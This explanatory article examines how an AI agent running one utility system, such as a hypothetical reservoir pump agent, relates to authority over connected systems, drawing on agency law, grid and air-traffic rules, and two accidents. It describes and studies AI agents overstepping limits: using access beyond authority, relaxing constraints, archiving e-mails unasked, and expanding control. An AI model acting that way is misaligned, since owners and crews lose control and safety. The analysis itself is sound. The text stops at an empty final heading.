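# How an AI agent that runs one system should respect authority over the systems connected to it

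## What is an agent with authority over one system among many?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by issuing commands through software tools. An operational agent runs equipment by reading measurements from a plant or network and changing settings such as pump speeds, valve positions or battery charging. It usually runs a single system, which depends on other systems that belong to somebody else. For example, a waterworks needs electricity, and a power grid needs data lines. An agent that runs its own system well will eventually find that it could get better results by also adjusting a neighbour's equipment. Whether it may do so depends on who has authority over that equipment, and an agent can easily have the technical means without the authority.

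*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles and communication networks, describes most agents as a loop. The agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, adds the result to its memory and repeats until some condition ends the run. The reasoning part is now often a large language model, which by itself only produces text, so engineers give it a list of tools with a description of each. When the model writes a call to a tool, ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text for the next round. One tool may read a water level, another may run a simulation and a third may open a valve, but all three look much alike to the model. The full record of actions and results in one run is the agent's trajectory. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can build up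 from one round to the next and that some actions have irreversible effects.

An agent's access is whatever it is technically able to do through its tools. Its authority is what its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, has entrusted to it. Its scope is the stated limits of that authority (which systems, which actions, for how long). An agent oversteps when it acts outside its authority, whether or not any harm follows. Every connected system also has an owner, whoever has authority over it.

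An agent may have less access than its job requires, such as a login that works for only four of the five pumps it is supposed to run. That is a nuisance, but the agent will get an error message the first time it tries the fifth pump. It gets no such message when its access exceeds its authority. A shared account or a tool written for maintenance engineers will let it operate systems it has no authority over, much as a hotel cleaner's master key opens rooms that are not on the day's list.

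An agent can also exceed its authority without any stray password. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, gives the example of a dispatcher, who directs power flows from a control room. Part of the dispatcher's work is to pose an optimisation problem, such as finding generator settings that meet demand while keeping every line within its limits. If no such settings exist, an agent that is free to decide which problem to pose can relax one of the limits and solve the easier problem. It then exercises what the paper calls "an authority never granted". The breach is hard to detect afterwards because later checks use the relaxed limits. *A-CPES* attributes the problem to the way energy companies authorise single actions, such as one switching order or one changed setting, while an agent works out its own actions from a goal, such as "keep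 the reservoir full", that doesn't specify which switches are off limits.

### How one system depends on another

Two systems are interdependent when the state of each affects how the other works. In the classic account, *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as disruptions that spread from one infrastructure to others. They distinguish four kinds of interdependence, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions for a course on health care delivery.

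Two systems are physically interdependent when each needs the material output of the other, as a coal-fired power station and a railway do. In a cyber interdependence, information passes between the systems. For example, a power grid relies on computerised control systems, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), to monitor and steer it.

Geographic interdependence comes from nearness alone. Suppose a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. Damage to the bridge can disrupt traffic, electricity and communications at once, even though the traffic has no effect on the other two. The last kind, logical interdependence, covers every other mechanism and often involves human decisions, as when low petrol prices lead more people to drive on holiday, causing congestion.

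The four kinds can overlap, and an agent could notice some more easily than others from its own instruments. A pump's power supply affects its readings every second, but the bridge doesn't affect any system's readings until it fails. An agent with years of faultless data from the cable would therefore still not know about the power line beside it.

### The pump agent

In a hypothetical case, a town's water utility puts an agent in charge of the pumps that fill its reservoir. At full power the pumps draw 4 megawatts (MW) from a feeder, a line that carries electricity from a substation to a district. A separate company, the electricity distributor, runs the feeder, which is rated for 20 MW. Other customers now draw 15 MW from it, so the total is 19 MW. From 6 to 9 pm they will draw 17 MW, bringing the total to 21 MW, 1 MW over the rating. An overloaded line heats up, and if the distributor's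 protective equipment disconnects it, the pumps stop along with everything else on the feeder.

The reservoir is 70% full and must stay above 50%. Running the pumps at half power saves 2 MW and lowers the level by 3 percentage points an hour.

The agent has authority only over the pumps, but a shared maintenance account also gives it the access to close the distributor's tie switch, a normally open switch between two lines. Closing it would move 3 MW to another line and leave the pumps at full power. The agent cannot see whether a repair crew is working on that other line, but it can ask the distributor's control room, which answers in about ten minutes.

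It has four options.

| Option | Feeder load, 6 to 9 pm | Reservoir at 9 pm | Equipment the agent operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve its own pumps | 19 MW | 61% | The water utility's |
| Close the tie switch | 18 MW | 70% | The distributor's |
| Ask the distributor | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | None |
| Do nothing | 21 MW | 70%, if the feeder holds | None |

The switch gives the lowest load and the fullest reservoir, so a program that scored the options on those two columns alone would pick it. But neither column accounts for the possible crew or anything else the distributor may know about its own network. Slowing the pumps does almost as well, leaving the reservoir at 61%, which is 11 points above the floor. The agent can also combine options, for instance by asking straight away and halving the pumps at 6 pm if no answer has come.

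The case is harder if the reservoir is at 51% and everything else is the same. At half power, the level would fall to the 50% floor in twenty minutes, so the agent can't keep the pumps slowed through a three-hour peak. If it sends its question when it slows the pumps, an answer would arrive about ten minutes before the reservoir reaches the floor. If the distributor refuses or doesn't reply, every option within the agent's authority either lets the reservoir fall below its floor or runs the feeder above its rating. Using the switch would avoid both, if no one is working on the line.

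### What AI agents do in grids and plants in 2026

Zhang, Sun and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that agents which take a goal and pursue it through a whole cycle of grid operation "remain rare in energy", and the few prototypes act on simulators.

One of those prototypes works on a problem much like the pump agent's. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a power network with overloaded lines, voltages out of range or customers cut off. The agents could open and close switches, place batteries or reduce customers' load. A planning agent listed actions, and an executing agent applied them to a sandboxed copy of the network, where mistakes harm nobody. A validating agent then recalculated the flows. If the plan had failed or caused new trouble, the validating agent reversed the changes and called for another plan. The researchers tested the system on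 standard model networks and present it as exploratory, not ready for production.

Grid-Agent's instructions tell its planner to use switches first, batteries second and cuts in load last. This is good practice for a company that runs the entire network, since customers lose nothing when power is rerouted. But the same order would lead the pump agent to use the tie switch first and reduce the load from its own pumps last. Grid-Agent's mathematical description of a network specifies which lines are switchable but not who owns them.

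*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, analyzes power grids but operates no equipment, so a mistake reaches a real grid only through a person who acts on it. An engineer types a request, such as how losing a particular line would affect the grid, and the agents choose the right numerical solver, run it and explain the result. Every number in the answer has to come from a stored solver output, not from the language model. All the models that the team tried succeeded on a standard test network of 118 nodes. A misreported voltage limit can still end up in a dispatch decision, so the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that trusted tools produce the numbers and that they be checked separately before an operator reads them.

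Agents that give advice have already moved from the laboratory into working control rooms. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, the local branch of the State Grid company uses an agent called Guangqing in some twenty settings, from dispatch to maintenance. Zhang Mengyue and colleagues (2026), in *杭州来了位AI调度员* ("An AI dispatcher comes to Hangzhou"), watched it work on 6 August, the city's 24th hot day in a row. Demand in one district was climbing and a substation risked overload. The head of the shift typed in the problem, and the agent returned a load map, an analysis and a plan for moving load to other supply routes. This was essentially the tie-switch manoeuvre, except that human dispatchers, who hold authority over the whole city network, issue the orders. The shift head says the agent saves them at least half an hour each time.

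Al-Refai and colleagues note that GAIA, a language model for dispatch work, also leaves final decisions to dispatchers. They observe that advice can steer an operator who is short of time, and they ask designers to clearly separate the privileges for advising, supervising and operating equipment. A team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology proposes to give agents a larger role in three stages, as Zhu Hanbin (2026) reports in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* ("New study proposes a framework for language-model agents in grid dispatch"). The team would start with specialised agents for tasks such as forecasting and incident analysis, then spread them across the control room's desks, and finally have a hierarchy of agents carry out dispatch from end to end, still under human supervision.

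The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Yokogawa's first results include a 10 to 15% reduction in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and far fewer manual interventions.

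These controllers, though, are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and are not language models. The actions open to such a controller are typically fixed before it starts work, a point Zhang, Sun and colleagues emphasize. Engineers can therefore examine and test those actions in advance, as they would any other equipment. A language-model agent's actions depend on what it has just read and remembered and on which tools it has, so the tie switch can become part of its plan without anyone having put it there.

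The closest real arrangement to the pump agent's is in the data-centre business. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* describes Emerald AI, whose software helps data centres lower their demand when the grid is short of power. The utility sends a request, and the software turns it into reductions that the data centre can manage. Both sides agree the terms beforehand. The utility specifies the size, notice, frequency and duration of the cuts it may request, and the data centre sets floors that protect its critical work. Emerald AI's head of product says that utilities "retain full dispatch authority". In the pump example, a standing agreement would set the conditions under which the agent halves its pumps, and the distributor would decide when to invoke it.

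In some larger deployments, it is harder to tell whether an AI system advises or controls. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes an AI platform that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The gain its operator quantifies is in planning, where analyzing river inflow and preparing the operating plan now take about ten minutes instead of one to two hours. Santee Cooper, a power and water utility in South Carolina, told reporters that it would use agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which processes. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the companies it oversees to file a complete inventory of their AI systems because, as Utility Dive reports, the extent of such systems in the state's utilities "remains unclear". The companies may find it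 hard to comply fully, since an expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

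## Why should the agent hold back if acting on another system would help?

The pump agent can close the distributor's tie switch, and by its own calculations that is the best option. Some reasons for leaving the switch alone depend on what the agent doesn't know, so they weaken as its information improves. Others concern who is accountable for the distributor's network and who has the right to run it, and would still hold if the agent knew everything the distributor knows.

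### What the agent cannot see

Closing the switch could make the other line live while a repair crew, unseen by the agent, believes it to be dead. Suppose that closing the switch is worth $2,000 more than halving the pumps if the line is free, and costs $1,000,000 if a crew is there. Call the gain g, the loss L and the chance of a crew p. Compared with halving the pumps, closing the switch brings on average

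(1 − p) × g − p × L

which is positive only if p is below g/(g + L). Here that is 2,000/1,002,000, or about 0.2%.

A year has 8,760 hours, so if crews spend even 18 of them on the line, the chance of finding one there at a random hour is above 0.2%. Small errors in this estimate can turn an expected gain into a loss. Closing the switch gains about $1,000 on average if the true chance is 0.1%, but loses about $8,000 if it is 1%. An agent with only a general knowledge of power lines can't tell these cases apart.

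An agent may be better informed than that, perhaps better than the distributor's own staff. Being right 99% of the time about whether a crew is on the line would still not be enough, since the calculation requires 99.8%. But an agent with a live feed of the distributor's work permits might reach that figure, and the calculation would then favour closing the switch. Higher stakes can also favour closing it. With the reservoir at 51%, keeping the pumps at full power might be worth $250,000, and closing the switch would then be worthwhile if the chance of a crew being on the line were below 20%.

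The calculation supports restraint when the gain is small and the unseen loss is large, as is usually the case, but it doesn't support a general ban on acting on other systems. It also leaves out the option of asking the control room, which would take ten minutes and could replace the agent's estimate with a fact.

### When several agents can reach the same switch

Now suppose that ten agents, working for different customers of the distributor, all have access to the switch while a crew is on the line. Each is careful and has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the line is free. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them closes the switch is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one does.

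Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each of N agents wants to take an action only if its true value is positive, but each estimates that value with a random error. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of judging it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, so with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

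In the model, the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. This happens even though no agent is selfish or biased towards acting. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

Agents can escape the curse by pooling what they know or by setting a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. Agents can also agree to defer, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Any rule that picks a single decider will do. Even letting the tallest agent decide works almost as well in the model as raising the threshold. Ownership is also such a rule, and a much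 better one than height, because the distributor is the party most likely to know where its crews are.

The 40% figure assumes that each agent errs independently, which may be far from true for AI agents. Ten copies of one model reading the same faulty data could easily make the same mistake. In the extreme case, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance that at least one errs drops back to 5%. That is an improvement if they share one switch. But if each has access to a different switch in a different town, there is a 5% chance that all ten go wrong at once, and the expected number of wrong closures is still one half.

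The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people mistake the unilateralist's curse for a flaw inherent in being an agent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without communicating, but each typically has to know or estimate how many others there are. The pump agent doesn't know who else holds the shared maintenance account.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, discusses the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the state of the war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that in ages of excessive deference some unilateral action may have been a useful correction. The objection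 has less force against the pump agent's restraint, because a whistleblower goes around an institution that is hiding something. As far as the agent knows, the distributor is hiding nothing, and it answers questions within ten minutes. The agent can also still tell its principal that the distributor is making a mistake.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to omissions. Bostrom and colleagues call it unilateral "spoiling" when one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose the distributor can save the feeder only if five large customers all reduce their load, and the pump agent alone refuses. The agent has then overridden everyone else's judgement, even though it hasn't touched their equipment. Even if the distributor hadn't asked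 it to reduce load, leaving the pumps at full power through the peak would overload the feeder.

The objection that failing to act can also cause harm is therefore still valid, and it is a reason for the agent to use its own pumps. It is a reason to use the distributor's switch only once the agent has no useful actions of its own left, as may happen with the reservoir at 51%. That situation is an emergency and needs separate rules.

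### Two controllers on one network

Besides not knowing about a crew, the agent might not know what the distributor's control room is doing. Suppose the other line has room for another 4 MW. The agent moves 3 MW onto it just as the control room, dealing with trouble elsewhere, moves another 3 MW onto it. Either step would have been safe alone, but together they exceed the limit by 2 MW. The operators then find that a switch is closed when their plan shows it as open, so they open it. The agent sees the feeder overloaded again and closes the switch. Bostrom and colleagues mention the risk of such a wasteful tug-of-war even where each action is reversible.

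This clash could also support the opposite conclusion, because a single controller of both networks would have seen both overloads and avoided the conflict. It would also have known about the crew and, with the line free, could have used the switch to keep the reservoir from falling. Divided control does this kind of harm at every evening peak, and occasionally far more. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) lists fragmented national supervision and the lack of anyone overseeing risks to the whole system among the causes of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The North American blackout of 2003, which the next section discusses, also crossed the boundaries between operators.

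This objection is right that efficiency is lost, but closing the switch without permission gives the distributor's network a second controller, with less information about the network than the first, instead of unifying control. The two owners can recover much of the lost efficiency by agreeing terms in advance, as Emerald AI's data centres and their utilities do. The distributor could also permit the agent to close the switch under stated conditions, which would bring that action within the agent's scope.

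Unified control also has drawbacks. Rost points out that a single decision-maker, however capable, is a single point of failure, and that separate, partly redundant institutions are less likely to all fail together. The objection to divided control is a good reason for owners to reconsider how they have divided the work, but it doesn't entitle the agent to redivide it for them.

### Agency law on the limits of authority

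The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is the standard summary of how US courts decide what people may do on behalf of others. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wishes it to act that way. This authority does not depend on whether the act turns out well, and the agent has a duty not to exceed it.

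No instruction covers everything, so the law also recognises implied authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant whose employer hands over a document at 3 pm that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the matter is urgent and the employer hasn't said how to send the document.

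In the same way, an instruction to keep the reservoir full implies authority to choose which pumps to run and how fast. It is much harder to argue that the instruction covers the tie switch. The assistant chose among services open to any customer, but operating the switch would be more like borrowing a neighbour's van because the keys were within reach. The water utility has no right to operate the switch itself, so the agent can't reasonably read its instruction as passing on that right.

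The shared maintenance account does not change this. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a man who agreed to buy old railcars for scrap, using an e-mail address at the domain of a company whose offices he shared. He took the railcars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an e-mail address shows that its holder has some connection with a firm but not what he may do for it. The court remarked that otherwise even the night watchman could bind the company. The parallel is loose, since the court was asking what the seller could reasonably believe, but a login is similarly poor evidence of how far its holder's authority extends.

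The pump agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because a program is not a person who can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott describes a program as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can escape liability for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic", meaning a personal outing unrelated to the job. The user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, so if the pump agent injures a crew, the water utility cannot use agency law to argue that the agent was on a frolic.

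Some scholars dispute this view of software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that the Restatement calls programs instruments only "at present", and describes a proposal to treat programs more like legal agents as they become more autonomous. Kolt also quotes an objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. Principals are not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so the change could excuse a program's user in exactly the cases where the program had most exceeded its authority.

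Agency law disciplines human agents largely through financial penalties. Those who exceed their authority can lose their pay, bear the cost of the deal themselves or owe damages. Desai and Riedl observe that software does not fear these penalties and cannot consent to the relationship. They propose using agency law to specify which harms to avoid, and relying on engineering for enforcement. Good design can leave a program very little of the freedom a human agent has to withhold something the principal should be told. On this approach, the legal idea of scope and the duty to keep the principal informed carry over to AI agents, but the penalties do not.

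Acting would still leave a gap in accountability. If the agent closes the switch and something goes wrong, the distributor has to explain a decision it never made to its customers and crew. The water utility may be liable for a decision it didn't know about. The distributor's log might show only that somebody used the maintenance account. A better log would show who acted, but however good the agent's reasons were, the distributor would still have to answer for a network state it didn't choose.

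The law makes narrow exceptions to the need for consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions one, agency of necessity, which applies to emergencies. Otherwise, agency law mainly helps principals. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal, which in the pump example is the water utility, while the distributor is a third party. For this reason, Kolt argues that AI agents should consider wider interests, since their actions can harm people who never engaged them. The distributor's claim to control its own switch has to rest on something other than the agent's loyalty.

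### The owner's right to decide

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) begin *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with an example in which Emily asks an agent to suggest which e-mails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of them. She checks and finds that nothing important is gone. The researchers still count this as a breach, because Emily had asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

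To measure such breaches, the researchers built tasks in which an agent could overstep, and varied whether doing so directly harmed safety or privacy. In a controlled comparison, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't. A test that checked only for direct harm would therefore miss many breaches. The comparison doesn't establish whether breaches without direct harm matter, but the researchers say they erode trust and the user's sense of control.

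Most of the harm from lost trust comes from the general practice of agents acting on other systems, and very little from any single act. A sceptic can fairly count lost trust as another harm when weighing a single act, but that calculation leaves out most of it. Suppose every agent may close the tie switch whenever it calculates that doing so would do more good than harm. A crew that finds the switch open cannot count on it staying open, because their safety then depends on the judgement of every agent with access. The distributor's exclusive authority over the switch protects crews even if each of those agents is usually right, and it has some value even on days when nobody is working on the line.

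Rost approaches the same question through the "expert/boss fallacy", the philosopher David Estlund's term for assuming that whoever knows best thereby has the right to be in charge. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but did not let the score determine the sentence. Similarly, if the pump agent is better informed than the control room, it can explain to the operators why they should close the switch and leave the decision to them. Rost cautions that this division between advising and deciding lasts only as long as the people being advised can still judge the advice for themselves.

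### Why the agent's remit tends to grow

In political theory, the principle of subsidiarity assigns each decision to the lowest level of authority that can make it effectively. Rost explains that the principle has two parts that can conflict. Effectiveness favours a higher level when lower ones demonstrably can't cope. But communities also have an interest in running their own affairs, so self-determination favours the lower level even when a higher one would do better.

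Self-determination is a rather weak argument for leaving an electricity company in control of its switch, since no community governs itself through the switch. Effectiveness is a better argument, and it also favours leaving the decision with the company. The water utility and the distributor can settle a 1 MW overload between themselves, so nobody needs authority over both.

Rost mainly discusses a much larger case, a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government. Such a system would be able to see how each area of policy affects the others, so it would have "a structural incentive to expand its purview in the name of coordination". The same reasoning applies to the pump agent. The tie switch affects the pumps, but so do the distributor's maintenance schedule, whatever supplies the substation, and the other customers, who account for most of the feeder's load. The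 agent could defend each extension of its control as a way to keep the reservoir full. It wouldn't need to want power to do this, only to have a goal and a good understanding of what the goal depends on. Because almost everything in a town eventually affects its pumps, a rule that the agent may act wherever it would help sets no clear limit on what it may control.

Rost describes two other routes to the same result. In one, the system acts beyond its mandate in a crisis, the intervention works, and the authorities approve it afterwards. In the other, lower levels of government are impressed by how well the system performs and hand over one task after another by proper means. If an owner extends the pump agent's scope in this second way, the agent never oversteps, because the owner has authorised every step, but the owner may still give away far more control than it intended.

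Rost's argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and it concerns a system far more capable than a pump controller. An agent with five pumps and no other access can hardly expand its control. But the incentive to expand comes from having a goal and seeing what that goal depends on, and neither requires superintelligence. The concern is reasonable wherever an agent has access to more than it has authority over.

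Rost thinks institutions can be designed to handle the problem, with limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed beforehand and an independent body to rule on disputed boundaries. Advisory checks may be too weak. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at their own level. If enough do, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it can lawfully keep it. Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among member governments and did not accept that it had overstepped.

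## How do human operators of connected systems divide authority?

Grid operators and air traffic controllers have long faced the pump agent's problem. Both professions have written rules for it, and official investigators have examined what happened when the rules failed.

### Who gives orders on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and regulators can fine companies that break them. The standards assign duties to roles, and one company may hold several roles. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in one area, and a balancing authority keeps generation there matched to demand. Generator operators run power stations, and distribution providers deliver electricity to customers. A reliability coordinator monitors a wider region containing many of these areas.

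Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, a transmission operator must keep its own area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". An operating instruction is a command to change or preserve the state of equipment, not a discussion of options. So a transmission operator that wants a power station to produce less orders the station's operator to reduce output, rather than taking over the station's controls. Under NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017), the reliability coordinator can likewise act directly or issue instructions across its whole region.

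When a transmission operator finds a line operating above its limit, it must start its operating plan, which may begin with its own switches. If they aren't enough, it can instruct a generator to change its output or a distribution provider to cut off some customers (load shedding). The person who receives a spoken instruction repeats it back, and the issuer confirms that it was understood. The distribution provider then disconnects the customers itself. Afterwards, the transmission operator tells the reliability coordinator what it did, and the coordinator can issue further instructions if the region is still at risk.

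A recipient may refuse an instruction only if it is physically impossible to carry out or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC sets the same limits on refusing a reliability coordinator's instructions. A recipient may not refuse just because it thinks an instruction is unwise or expensive. If it can't comply, it must tell the issuer, who would otherwise rely on an action that won't happen. It must also be able to produce the requirement behind the refusal.

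These instructions are binding in ordinary conditions too. A 2014 NERC draft of IRO-001-4 explains that the federal regulator wanted them to be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies". This also means operators don't have to argue about whether an emergency has begun.

Transmission operators have no such power over each other. An operator must help another in the same coordinator's region if asked and able, but only if the requester has already carried out its own comparable emergency procedures, so an operator can't ask a neighbour to cut off customers while sparing its own. Each operator must also warn its neighbours when its operations could cause an emergency for them, and must obtain whatever data it needs about equipment outside its area, though it has no authority to control that equipment. If two operators have different limits for the same line, say 900 MW and 800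 MW, they must use the lower one.

TOP-001 doesn't cover water utilities, but its logic applies fairly well to the pump agent. The distributor could instruct the agent to halve its pumping. The agent could refuse if this would break a legal minimum for firefighting water, but not because pumping later would cost more. It could ask the distributor to close the tie switch, but could not order this or close the switch itself. It would have a stronger claim to that help if it had already slowed its own pumps.

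### How an aircraft passes from one controller to the next

An aircraft may cross several controllers' areas in an hour, so air traffic controllers need a way to transfer authority as well as divide it. In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration Order JO 7110.65, last amended in July (FAA, 2026), makes each controller responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace.

The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* describes the handoff, the usual way one controller transfers an aircraft to another. Before the aircraft reaches the second controller's airspace, the first controller reports its position, identity and altitude, along with anything else the second needs to know, such as an assigned heading. The second controller checks that the aircraft on the screen matches this description. If the aircraft has to be lower or slower to enter safely, the second controller must impose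 that restriction before accepting the handoff. By accepting, the second controller approves the aircraft's entry. The first controller then resolves any remaining conflicts with other traffic and tells the pilot to switch to the second controller's radio frequency.

Once one air traffic controller has begun handing an aircraft to another, the first needs the second's spoken approval to change its path, altitude or speed. The second normally can't take control until the aircraft crosses the boundary between their airspaces, even if the pilot is already on the second controller's frequency. During those few minutes, neither controller can turn the aircraft without the other knowing beforehand, even for a good reason.

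When an aircraft will cross only the corner of a neighbouring sector and changing frequencies isn't worthwhile, the first controller can keep talking to the pilot and make a "point out" to the neighbour. The first controller still needs the neighbour's approval before the aircraft enters, and again before any change to its flight. Between high-altitude sectors the neighbour can approve by computer, but silence never counts as approval, so if the neighbour takes no action, the first controller has to ask by voice.

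A controller's duty to consult depends on which airspace an instruction affects, not on where the aircraft is at the time. Under the order's paragraph *Coordinate Use of Airspace*, a controller who wants to change an aircraft's heading, route, speed or altitude must first ensure coordination with every controller whose area the change affects.

Doing this by voice for every flight would be slow, so facilities settle routine cases beforehand. FAA's *Letters of Agreement (LOA)* covers the written agreements in which facilities set out joint procedures. Controllers may also let aircraft into each other's airspace under "prearranged coordination", but only if the facility has published the procedure. The principle behind these arrangements, stated in the order's rules for transfers between separate facilities, is that only one unit may control an aircraft at any given time.

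### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) found that the blackout began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the network around Cleveland and Akron.

FirstEnergy had the authority to shed load but lacked the information it needed to do so. Its operators didn't notice when their control-room alarms failed at 2:14 pm. At 2:32 pm, an operator at neighbouring American Electric Power phoned to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm to match the report. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining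 lines. The operators didn't begin to grasp how serious the situation was until the last twenty minutes or so.

The reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to have the wider view and to direct FirstEnergy if necessary. But the software it used to work out the state of the grid from measurements had not been working properly since about 12:15 pm. An analyst corrected an error in its data and then forgot to turn its automatic runs back on. The software also lacked data on another failed line. It was working properly again at about 4:04 pm, two minutes before the failure began to spread uncontrollably. A second coordinator, PJM, oversaw the neighbouring company, and the two coordinators had no joint procedure for handling a problem that one saw in the other's area.

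The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 pm might have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted about 61,800 MW. FirstEnergy's operators didn't do this, and the area had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell.

This complicates the case for a strict rule of restraint. If an outsider had understood the situation and been able to disconnect part of Cleveland, millions of people might have kept their power. But nobody understood the whole situation that afternoon. American Electric Power knew about its own end of a shared line, and MISO's software was not working. An outsider who cut off the wrong load could have made matters worse. The task force recommended better monitoring, clearer authority for coordinators in emergencies and wider use of automatic protection. In 2005, the US Congress allowed reliability standards,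 which had been voluntary, to become legally binding.

Some current rules directly address these failures. TOP-001 requires operators to assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes and to report unplanned failures of monitoring equipment that last 30 minutes or more. Regular assessments might have helped FirstEnergy, since an hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the point when the outages began to spread uncontrollably. The reporting rule wouldn't have helped, because FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarms had failed.

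### Two orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, an aircraft crew over the German town of Überlingen received two opposite orders, whereas in Ohio nobody gave the order that was needed. This account follows the 2004 investigation report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation.

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing freighter with a crew of two were on crossing paths at the same altitude, under the control of a centre in Zurich. A single controller was working two stations there while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that warns of conflicts. The controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.

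Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft, known as TCAS, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. TCAS exchanges signals between aircraft and works out opposite manoeuvres for them. The Boeing's crew obeyed it. The Tupolev's crew, who had already begun to descend, kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend without knowing what TCAS had ordered. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

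The investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS that applied to the Tupolev's crew were incomplete and partly contradictory. The airline's own manual described air traffic control as a more important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew trained on that manual could reasonably believe that the controller's instructions took priority over those from TCAS.

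The investigators recommended that TCAS take precedence, and the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order to climb or descend even if a controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. For less than a minute, TCAS, which tracks only nearby aircraft, takes precedence over a controller who can see the whole sector. Its orders are the better guide during that time because it updates its information about every second and coordinates its orders with the equipment on the other aircraft.

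Controllers at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre also saw the danger when their system warned them about two minutes before the collision. They repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but couldn't get through. They were better informed than the Zurich controller but had no authority over either aircraft. If they could have radioed the pilots, they might have prevented the collision, or they might have added a third order to the two that already conflicted. With a working telephone, they could have warned Zurich without taking that risk. The pump agent also needs a working line to ask the distributor. Grid operators now have to test the backup for their control centre's data links at least every 90 days.

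### Which of these rules would suit an AI agent

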